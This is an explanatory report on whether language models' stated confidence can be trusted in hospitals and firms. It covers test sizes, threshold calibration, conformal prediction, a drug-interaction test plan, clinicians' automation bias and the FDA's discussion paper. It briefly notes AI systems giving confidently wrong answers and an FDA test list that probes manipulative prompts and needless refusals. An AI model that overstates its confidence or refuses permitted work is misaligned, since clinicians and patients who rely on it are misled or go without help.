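To make trust testable, a hospital or firm can test whether, for a particular task, set of cases and model version, answers with a stated confidence of at least $t$ (say, 95%) are wrong at most a fraction $r$ of the time. The limit $r$ is the cost of checking an answer divided by the cost of an error, so if a check costs a fiftieth as much as an error, $r$ is 2%.

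A model's stated confidence can be useful even if it is badly calibrated, as long as it identifies answers that are right often enough. For example, if answers marked 95% are right 99% of the time, the model is underconfident, but a doctor can still use them.

### How many answers a test needs

If a model is wrong on 2% of its accepted answers, the chance of seeing $n$ of them without an error is $0.98^n$. This drops below 5% at $n = 149$. A tester who scores 149 accepted answers and finds no errors therefore has 95% assurance, in the sense that a model with an error rate of 2% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time. For any limit $r$, the number needed is

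$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

which is roughly 3 divided by $r$.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Accepted answers needed, with no errors | Questions needed if one answer in five passes the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 149 | 745 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,975 |

The documentation for `reliability`, a software package for engineers, gives the same figure of 2,995 for testing a batch of parts, with a warning that a single failure voids the result.

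Many published tests are too small to support claims this strict. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) compared five models on 100 prescriptions containing 270 items. Even a perfect score on all 270 would not have established an error rate below 1%. Errors also tend to cluster within a prescription, which weakens the evidence further.

Running a model on 745 questions costs little, while getting experts to score the answers costs a lot. Fortunately, the claim concerns only accepted answers, so the experts need to score only about 149. (The tester should mix in some deferred answers so that the experts can't tell which ones the model was sure about.)

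Making a separate claim about each group of patients requires more testing. Ten groups each need their own 149 accepted answers, which takes about 7,450 questions in total. If all ten groups are unsafe and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. A hospital that tries out ten unsafe products faces the same risk.

A test that allows no errors will also reject many good models. The next table shows how many accepted answers a tester needs for a 2% limit when the test allows a few errors, and how often a safe model would pass.

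| Errors allowed | Accepted answers needed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 149 | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 32% | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 39% | 79% |
| 3 | 386 | 46% | 87% |

The smallest test that could be enough uses 149 accepted answers, but a model with half the permitted error rate would fail it more than three times in four. A test with about 1,000 accepted answers and up to 12 errors allowed would give that model a 79% chance of passing. It is therefore sensible to plan for several times as many answers as the minimum.

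The tester has to choose a row before starting. A tester who starts with 149 answers might, after an error, extend the test to 236, then 313, then 386. A model that is wrong exactly 2% of the time would then pass at one of the four stages about 11% of the time, more than double the intended 5%.

### Choosing the threshold from data

These figures take the threshold as given. Usually nobody knows beforehand whether to accept answers at 90%, 95% or 99%, and picking the threshold that looks best on the test cases favors lucky ones. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, published a method in July that allows for this:

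1. Fix a list of $K$ candidate thresholds before looking at any results.
2. Run the model on cases with known answers, and record a confidence score and whether each answer was right.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers $n$ and the errors $k$ among them.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate that has at most a $\delta/K$ chance of being too low, where $\delta$ is the total risk of a false guarantee.
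5. Use the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound at or below $r$. If there is none, report that the model can't meet the limit.

Trying $K$ thresholds requires dividing the total risk $\delta$ by $K$. With ten thresholds and a total risk of 5%, each threshold has to pass at 0.5%. For a 2% error limit, that takes 263 error-free answers, compared with 149 for a single threshold.

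Step 4 can use either of two bounds. Hoeffding's is a simple formula, where $\gamma$ is the permitted chance of being too low:

$$\frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

The Clopper-Pearson bound is the error rate $p$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly $\gamma$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \gamma$$

The choice of bound matters a great deal when the limit is strict. With 4 errors in 500 accepted answers and $\gamma$ at 5%, the observed error rate is 0.8%, the Clopper-Pearson bound is about 1.8%, and Hoeffding's is 6.3%. To meet a 2% limit, Hoeffding's bound needs 3,745 answers even if none of them is wrong. *COIN* (2025), an earlier method built on the same two bounds, offers Hoeffding's as the faster calculation when there are many thresholds. But it saves only a few seconds of computing and can require thousands of extra expert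 judgments, so a hospital should use Clopper-Pearson.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models on two sets of general-knowledge questions, using semantic entropy as the confidence score. They randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table shows results for four of the models on trivia questions with a 5% limit, the strictest they tried.

| Model | Error rate without deferral | Splits with a usable threshold | Share of answers accepted | Error rate among accepted answers |
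| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 66 | 24% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 96 | 39% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 100 | 62% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 100 | 72% | 4.2% |

These results use the Clopper-Pearson bound. With Hoeffding's bound, six of the seven models had no usable threshold in any split. Llama made more errors than Qwen2.5-14B but had more answers accepted, presumably because its scores separated right answers from wrong ones better.

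The results are encouraging, but the proof doesn't quite cover the procedure that produced them. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every score in the calibration data as a threshold, without dividing $\delta$ by the number tried, and kept the loosest one that passed. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but that procedure has to stop at the first threshold that fails, and theirs continued. In two cases, the average error rates among accepted answers were 5.5% and 5.7%, above the 5% limit. The method had found a threshold in only 14 and 1 of the 100 splits, respectively, so those thresholds probably passed by chance.

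Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proved that this kind of problem can occur with a related method. In the example they constructed, choosing the loosest passing threshold pushes the error rate above the promised level, even though all the cases come from the same source. Loosening a threshold can lower the observed error rate as well as raise it, so a bad threshold can look good after a run of correct answers. Their remedy uses separate data to propose thresholds, certify a safe starting point and make the final choice.

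Stopping at the first failure is simpler. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts at the strictest threshold, loosens it step by step, and keeps the last one that passed before the first failure. This doesn't require dividing by $K$, because an unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the first unsafe one passes, and the probability of that is at most $\delta$. But the scan has to start at a threshold that accepts enough answers. Kotte allowed thresholds that accepted as few as 20 answers, and even if all 20 are correct, they can't establish an error rate below 10%, so some of the scans may have stopped too early.

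A hospital with enough cases can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it on another. The second test then involves only one threshold, so the figures in the first two tables apply directly.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead guarantees coverage, which is how often a set of answers, such as "pneumonia or heart failure", contains the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It takes $n$ cases with known answers that were not used to train the model, and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so a high score means the model was badly wrong.

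For 90% coverage, $\alpha$ is 0.1. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes as its cutoff the score at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 500 cases this is the 451st score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. A patient with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% would get a set of two.

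The rule works because the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in a combined ranking, so its chance of being among the lowest 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. This holds however bad the model is, although a terrible model will produce large sets.

The method needs a probability for each possible answer. For OpenAI's models, Machcha and colleagues got these from the token probabilities available through the company's interface. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) describes a version of the method for models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

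### What the guarantees assume and promise

Both kinds of guarantee assume that the new case is exchangeable with the scored ones, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Drawing all the cases independently from the same source satisfies this assumption (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). A change in the patients, the law or the product can break it, and the guarantee then no longer holds, but the software gives no warning.

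In 16 trials, Kotte set a threshold on one collection of questions and applied it to another, with a limit of 10% on the error rate. The error rate exceeded that limit in 14 trials. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't help, because the models were wrong at least 40% of the time on the new questions.

Coverage is also an average over cases. A system with 90% coverage overall could have 95% for 80% of patients and 70% for the other 20%, since $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 70 = 90$. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which the prediction sets always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%. A system can likewise meet a limit on the error rate among accepted answers while making far more errors for one group than for another.

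A tester can fix this for groups named in advance by calibrating each one separately, though this requires many more scored cases. It can't be fixed for every individual, because an exact guarantee for each question is impossible with a finite number of cases unless one makes strong assumptions, according to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026).

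The coverage guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a tester might have drawn, so coverage with any one set can fall below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 scored cases, a system built for 90% coverage will typically have a true coverage between 88% and 92%. With 100 cases, the range is about 84% to 95%. The threshold method is stricter because its guarantee holds for all but a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets.

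### Is anything useful left?

A coverage guarantee is easy to meet with sets that include nearly every option. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open models on exam questions in both languages. Coverage came within 0.6 points of its target in all 24 settings. But at 90% coverage, the sets contained on average 63% of the options for the better model in English and 89% for the weaker one in Arabic. Sets chosen at random would need 90% of the options to reach the same coverage. Two-thirds of the weaker model's Arabic sets listed every option.

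The better model gave a set with a single option for only 23% of the English questions, and the weaker model for about 1%. When a set had only one option, that option was right less than 90% of the time. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which averages over large and small sets, but a doctor would be wrong to read a one-option set as "90% sure".

Free-text answers are harder still. *TECP* (2025) sampled ten answers per question from several open models, and at 90% coverage the prediction sets held close to nine of the ten. On a yes-or-no question, a set is useful only if it contains a single answer, so conformal prediction becomes another way of deciding when to defer.

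Better models give smaller sets, so these results probably understate what current models can do. But a 90% target is pointless for a model whose single best answer is already correct on 96.5% of exam questions. Only a target of 98% or 99% would add information.

Deferral has a limit that no choice of score can remove. If a model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of all questions and the limit is $r$, Kotte shows that the share of deferred questions must be at least

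$$\frac{\mu - r}{1 - r}$$

A model with a 12% error rate must defer at least 10.2% of its answers to bring the error rate on the rest down to 2%. Deferring that few is enough only if all the deferred answers, the ones it is least confident in, are wrong. Real confidence scores separate wrong answers from right ones much less well. Mariya's better model was wrong on 43.9% of the English questions, and deferring the least confident 80% lowered the error rate on the rest to 9.8%, still far above 2%.

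Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and error limit (up to 20%). The best statistical method certified only 80. Most of these were on an easy task, extracting data into a fixed format, where the models had an error rate of about 3%. Error rates at the certified thresholds did stay within their limits on test data. All six models were open models much weaker than today's best, but the formula applies to any model.

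A model that often defers can still be worth using. If a check costs \$200 and an error costs \$10,000, as before, and 0.5% of accepted answers are wrong, accepting an answer without a check saves \$150 on average. A test with 149 accepted answers, each scored by three experts at \$200 per expert, costs \$89,400, which takes 596 accepted answers to recover. If one answer in five is accepted, that requires about 2,980 questions. A large hospital could ask that many in a month or two, but a small law firm might not reach that number before the provider replaces the model.

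### A test plan for drug interactions

Checking for drug interactions is a good candidate for such a test, because the question is narrow and comes up many times a day. When a doctor orders a new drug for an adult patient on a general ward, the model reads the medication list and answers yes or no to whether the new drug has a serious interaction with anything on it. An interaction is serious if a pharmacist would change the treatment because of it. The order skips the pharmacist's check only if the model answers "no" with a confidence of at least $t$.

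Each order should count as one answer, even though it involves several pairs of drugs. If a patient already takes eight drugs and the model is wrong on 1% of pairs, it will make at least one error on about 8% of such orders.

The plan tests two claims:

- Among confident "no" answers, at most 1% miss a serious interaction.
- Among serious interactions, at most 5% receive a confident "no".

The second claim is necessary because serious interactions may be rare. If only 1 order in 100 involves one, a program that always answers "no" satisfies the first claim without using any information about the drugs.

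#### Reference answers and scoring

An existing database is not a reliable answer key for testing a model, because databases can disagree. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared three databases on 107 interactions. Micromedex rated 61% of them major, Drugs.com 22% and Lexicomp 16%. A model that matched Micromedex perfectly would be marked wrong on many of these interactions if Lexicomp were the answer key.

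Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, ran into this problem with 101 intensive-care patients. ChatGPT-5 raised 349 alerts for pairs on which the UpToDate database listed no interaction. Agreement on how to classify each patient's interactions was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ceylan and colleagues treat UpToDate as a comparator, not as the truth, so the low agreement can't show which system was wrong. (The study also reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient but serious ones in 84 of the 101, which can't both be right if they count the same thing.)

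*Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a better example to follow. Three clinical pharmacists independently reviewed each of 750 scenarios and settled disagreements by consensus. The hospital's panel should do the same without seeing the model's answers, and keep the individual votes so that contested cases can be identified. A second panel should then review the cases where the first panel and the model disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would bias the result in the model's favor.

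Someone with no stake in the outcome should run the test on recent local orders that have never been online. Blotske and colleagues published their scenarios, which helps other researchers, but newer models may have been trained on them.

#### Threshold, size and groups

The hospital first chooses $t$ using about 1,000 past orders. It then writes down the model version, the prompt, the threshold and the rule for passing, and changes none of them during the test.

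For the first claim, the model passes if at most three of 773 new confident "no" answers are misses. A model with a true miss rate of 0.25% would pass about 87% of the time. If one order in five gets a confident "no", the test takes 3,865 orders, each from a different patient, or about 39 days at 100 orders a day. For the second claim, the hospital collects 93 past orders with a confirmed serious interaction, and the model passes if it gives a confident "no" to at most one of them.

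Patients on blood thinners and patients with kidney disease should each have a separate test of the same size, because a miss could do them more harm. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, a review that also covers medication safety, reports that language models did well on common interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines newer than their training data. Cases involving newly approved drugs should therefore always go to the pharmacist, as should cases from any group with too few to test.

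#### The silent trial

The 3,865 orders should be live, with the model's answers hidden from staff while pharmacists check everything as usual. This is called a silent trial or shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how British radiologists used it for software that looks for abnormalities on chest X-rays, then reviewed the results afterwards.

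A silent trial exposes problems that past records hide, such as medication lists with missing entries. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that it can't show whether the system saves work or changes decisions, because nobody acts on the answers. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals put AI into use, found that silent trials vary widely and lack formal guidance. Without an outside standard, a hospital could later pick a convenient rule for passing, so it matters even more to write the rule down beforehand.

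#### Monitoring and retesting

After launch, pharmacists check 30 randomly chosen confident "no" answers a week, and the hospital suspends the system if they find four misses within four weeks. If the miss rate is still 1%, this happens by chance in about 3% of four-week periods. If the rate has risen to 5%, it happens in about 85%. The hospital also records what pharmacists decide on the deferred orders. Kotte proves that after an arbitrary change in the cases, no method that uses results only from accepted answers can guarantee the error rate while still accepting some. Pharmacists review the deferred orders anyway, so collecting these results requires no extra reviews.

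Some events should trigger a new test before anyone counts errors.

| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
| New model version, prompt or drug database | Suspend and repeat the full test |
| New type of ward or patient | Keep the pharmacist's check there until that group passes |
| New guideline on an interaction | Defer orders with those drugs and update the reference answers |
| Sharp change in the share of confident "no" answers | Suspend until someone finds the cause |
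| Four misses in four weeks | Suspend, find the cause and retest on new orders |

The first row depends on knowing that the model has changed. Ceylan and colleagues used the same product name and settings for two weeks but could not verify that OpenAI had kept the underlying model the same. A hospital should ask for a fixed version in its contract. It can also rerun the same 100 orders every week and compare the stated confidences with those from the original test. This comparison requires no new expert judgments.

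## Do people decide better when shown a model's uncertainty?

People sometimes decide better when they see a model's uncertainty, but seeing it can also cause new mistakes. In the plan for drug interactions, software selects which confident answers to accept. More often, a person reads the stated confidence and decides what to do, so the outcome also depends on how that person responds to it. The clearest evidence comes from clinicians.

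### When the model abstains

Simulations of deferral usually assume that when professionals are told a model has abstained, they decide as they would have without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 American clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Their model, which was not a language model, averaged two classifiers, one for chest X-rays and one for patient records. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

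Each clinician judged three cases without the model and then six with it. A randomly chosen 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that the researchers knew were mostly wrong. The table covers only the conditions for which the model's score was mostly wrong.

| | No model | Wrong score shown | Model abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
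| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Abstaining prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. Missed diagnoses rose less, and Jabbour and colleagues do not mark that increase as significant.

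When the model abstained, clinicians made fewer false diagnoses but missed more real cases, and their overall diagnostic accuracy hardly changed (62%, against 63% with no model). They may have taken the abstention as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, although each had confirmed before starting that it could be present or absent when the model abstained. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Because the cases without the model always came first, practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference.

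Experience with decision-support tools may help. Missed treatments rose from 35% to 37% among clinicians who had used such tools before, and from 30% to 43% among the rest. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

That study tried only one abstention message, whereas *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared four displays, though with 198 online participants who looked for animals in wildlife photographs. The AI system would defer on all the photographs. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the system had deferred. Accuracy was about 59% when they were also shown the system's guess, and about 56% when they were shown the guess alone.

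So hiding a system's low-confidence guesses probably helps. But each photograph involved a single yes-or-no question, whereas the clinicians saw scores for some conditions and none for others. A hospital could try asking clinicians to record their own view of every condition before they see any scores, which would make it harder to read a missing score as a "no".

### When the model shows a score

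A randomized trial with a language model had a better result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a numeric rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

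According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the rating was an average of ratings from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, not ChatGPT's own stated confidence. The light was green only if the average was 100%, and red if it fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, so most recommendations probably came with some kind of warning. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the rating together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. It is good evidence that a second opinion from several models can make doctors more careful, but weaker evidence that a single model's rating of its own answers would do the same.

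In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI system had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see the system's uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and they spent about 15% less time on each review. Greater trust and faster reviews are an improvement only if the physicians saved time on accurate outlines, because spending less time on wrong ones is dangerous.

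### Words, numbers and tone

A model can also express confidence in words, but people disagree about what such words mean. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was partly responsible for the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

An organization can assign probability ranges to words, as the UN's climate panel does by defining "likely" as at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. This doesn't help a doctor who needs at least 98% confidence, since "very likely" covers answers on both sides of that threshold. The doctor can compare a numerical confidence with the threshold and later with the outcomes.

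However, people misread numbers too. Bondi and colleagues cite research on how hard it is to communicate probabilities, and suggest that categories may be easier for readers without statistical training. As a reasonable compromise, software could compare the number with the threshold and show the reader "check this" or "no check needed". The wording would still need testing, as the clinicians' response to "defers to you" shows.

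*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured prose makes readers rely on a model too much, but found no study that tested this directly. People can also rely too much on a system that produces no prose. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing only a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

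Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians were each asked 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether the passages supported it, and could change their own answers.

| | Share of 736 answers that were right |
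| --- | --- |
| Physicians alone | 70.8% |
| Physicians with the model | 82.6% |
| The model alone | 87.5% |
| Perfect choice between physician and model | 94.0% |

The last two figures follow from the study's counts. The model helped the physicians a good deal, but they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. A perfect confidence score, showing them exactly when to trust the model, could have added at most 6.5 points beyond accepting everything.

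The physicians' judgment of the citations only partly substituted for such a score. When they had initially been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no passage seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing, but they suggest that a relevant-looking source can lead a professional to abandon a correct answer.

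### Lawyers and financial analysts

These results don't show how lawyers or financial analysts respond to a model's confidence. Lawyers and analysts can often check an answer against its source, so they could depend less on the confidence score than doctors do, unless they use that score to decide which sources to open.

Some experiments have used legal and financial tasks. Bondi and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen in which people used a risk score to make decisions about loans and pretrial detention. The participants did not properly account for how well the model performed, regardless of how the researchers presented the risk. But they were online workers, not bankers or judges. A law firm or fund that wants to know whether confidence scores help its staff would do better to run its own test than to rely on these results or the medical ones.

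### The limits of human review

Human review is a weak safeguard against a model's errors if the reviewer rarely sees an error, yet rules and company policies often rely on it. When a model is right 98% of the time, a reviewer sees 49 right answers, on average, before each wrong one. A reviewer with two minutes per answer can easily get used to approving answers.

Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received error-free advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, and about 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When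 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

AI support can also make it harder for professionals to tell when they are wrong. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, it made people looking for tooth decay more confident in both their right and wrong assessments. For students and general dentists, the difference in confidence between right and wrong assessments narrowed, so asking a reviewer how sure they are becomes less useful.

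*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in real clinics, which found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who had not. This is some evidence that doctors don't copy a chatbot's assessment wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong one, which is the case that matters for review.

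Directing a reviewer's attention with confidence scores can backfire. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and a reviewer who sees no scores catches 60 of them. With scores, the reviewer looks harder at doubtful answers and catches 80% of the errors there, but skims the confident ones and catches only 20%. If a share $s$ of the errors carries high confidence, the share missed is

$$0.8s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.2 + 0.6s$$

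This is below the original 40% only if $s$ is less than one third. In the medical exam test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, $s$ was about one fifth for GPT-5 and five sixths for GPT-4o (counting confidence above 80% as high), so the reviewer would miss 32 errors with GPT-5 and 70 with GPT-4o. The same display would help with one model and do serious harm with the other. (The catch rates are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own.)

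One way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to plant known ones among the answers and count how many they find. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. In a hospital, the software would have to remove any planted error before it could affect a patient.

### Are better decisions the right test?

Devic and colleagues argue that researchers should judge methods for measuring uncertainty by whether people make better decisions with them. They cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. This can happen if people give advice too little weight. If readers treat a stated 90% as 75%, overstating the confidence can bring them closer to the right decision.

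The opposing view is that a probability must be sound before anyone can use it. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, argue that doctors can use a model's confidence to decide which cases to re-examine, and auditors can check it against outcomes, only if the model becomes less confident when it is about to be wrong. They also point out that methods for deferral and conformal prediction take the probability as given. An exaggerated number would make the cost thresholds invalid and mislead a reader who trusted it.

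Both sides are right about different parts of the system. A hospital can keep an accurate probability in its software and test several ways of displaying it. It can reject a method because its AUROC is near 0.5, but good statistics alone don't justify accepting one. Almost all the scores that Jabbour and colleagues' system withheld were wrong, a far more accurate selection than real models manage, yet clinicians missed more treatments with the system than without it.

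Devic and colleagues also answer the objection that experiments with people are slow and expensive. Their example is a hospital sepsis-detection tool from the software company Epic, which performed poorly in use. Clinicians and nurses came to trust it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions, and a trial beforehand would probably have been cheaper.

### A trial of the person and the model together

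The drug-interaction task would suit such a trial. Each pharmacist would check 200 past orders at a realistic pace, and the model would be wrong on 20 of them. The researchers would randomly assign the pharmacists to four groups.

| What the pharmacist sees | What the group is for |
| --- | --- |
| The order only | Measures performance without the model |
| The order and the model's answer | Shows the effect of the answer |
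| The same, plus the model's confidence | Shows whether confidence adds anything |
| The same, but with the confidence scores shuffled between orders | Shows whether any number would have the same effect |

Devic and colleagues call for comparing the first three groups. The fourth group is worth adding because earlier research, noted by Chanda and colleagues, found that even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in an answer. Shuffled scores are acceptable only because the orders are old and no patient is at risk.

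All four groups should check the same orders. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes a pill-checking trial that used the same medications whether or not the AI system displayed its uncertainty, so differences in difficulty could not distort that comparison.

The main result is how many serious interactions each group misses, along with the number of false alarms and the time per order. The researchers should also report how often pharmacists adopt the model's answer when only the model is right, and how often they keep their own when only they are right, because an average can hide a drop in the second rate. They should compare each group with the model alone too, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did worse than the model they were using.

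The trial needs about 350 wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of model errors caught, if the decisions are independent. But decisions by the same pharmacist tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 wrong answers seen by one pharmacist are worth about seven independent ones, so each group needs about 52 pharmacists. If only four of the 20 errors carry high confidence, the same test on those four takes about 115 pharmacists per group. The trial should be large enough for this second test, because reviewers are most likely to skim past high-confidence errors.

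If showing the model's confidence helps on past orders, the hospital can repeat the comparison between the second and third groups on live orders, with another pharmacist checking every order before the patient receives the drug. This stage should last several months, because people may check less carefully after seeing the model be right a few hundred times.

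## What do regulators, courts and professional bodies ask for?

American regulators, courts and professional bodies ask for accuracy, monitoring and human review, but none has a general rule requiring evidence that a model's stated confidence is calibrated. The EU AI Act does not require it either. The closest anyone has come to such a requirement is an American discussion paper on medical devices, which has no legal force.

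### Medicine: a risk grid without numbers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, issued *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. The paper covers devices built on AI that generates text or other content, as language models do. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set expectations for the evidence companies must submit. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what it discusses.

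The FDA is considering a two-axis grid that would rate the risk of each device function by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence. The least independent functions provide information without directing anyone to act, such as a risk score for a future heart attack. Next are functions that direct an action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care, followed by those that act under a clinician's supervision and those that act alone.

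Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples for the second axis. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, and advising a patient on how to adjust insulin ranks high, though both only provide information. Prescribing antibiotics without supervision for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

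The grid resembles the earlier cost rule. Its harm axis corresponds to the cost of an error, and its independence axis reflects whether anyone is likely to catch the error in time. But the grid has no numbers, so nobody can derive a required confidence from it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also notes that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each region of the grid would require.

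A device's place on the grid can depend on what its users do with the confidence score. If a pharmacist reads every answer from the drug-interaction model, the model operates under supervision. If the hospital lets orders skip the pharmacist when the model's stated confidence is at least 95%, the model operates without supervision on those orders. A company that sells a confidence score would therefore have to specify which of these uses it has tested.

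The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to strong advice would not lower the risk. By the same reasoning, adding "70% confident" probably wouldn't either. The agency may also rank functions for patients as higher risk than those for professionals, because patients are less able to judge whether an output is reliable.

### Ten things to test

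Before a device goes on sale, the company would first test it without patients, which the FDA calls benchmarking. The idea comes from the exams and licensing that doctors go through. Innolitics lists ten elements, and each company would choose the ones that fit its device.

| Group | Element | Examples of what a test would probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Recognizing danger and escalating | Sending patients for care too late or too readily |
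| Safety | Staying within scope | Manipulative prompts, but also needless refusals |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence on contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Measurements and calculations | Doses by weight, unit conversions |
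| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clarity for patients, coercive language |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, long conversations |
| Generalizability | Performance in subgroups | Dialects, literacy levels, demographic groups |
| Agentic conduct | Carrying out tasks in several steps | Noticing tool errors, asking a person before irreversible actions |

Treating false confidence as a safety failure improves on the usual practice of reporting only accuracy. But the example covers only part of the problem, since GPT-4o's confident errors in the earlier exam tests were on ordinary questions with settled answers. Calibration is also hardest to measure on contested questions.

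The FDA has set no limit for this element. A company could report ECE, AUROC or the accepted-answer error rate, and a device can do well on one and badly on another. The element also applies to a device that displays no confidence score, because the device still needs a way to determine when to defer, but a company might argue otherwise.

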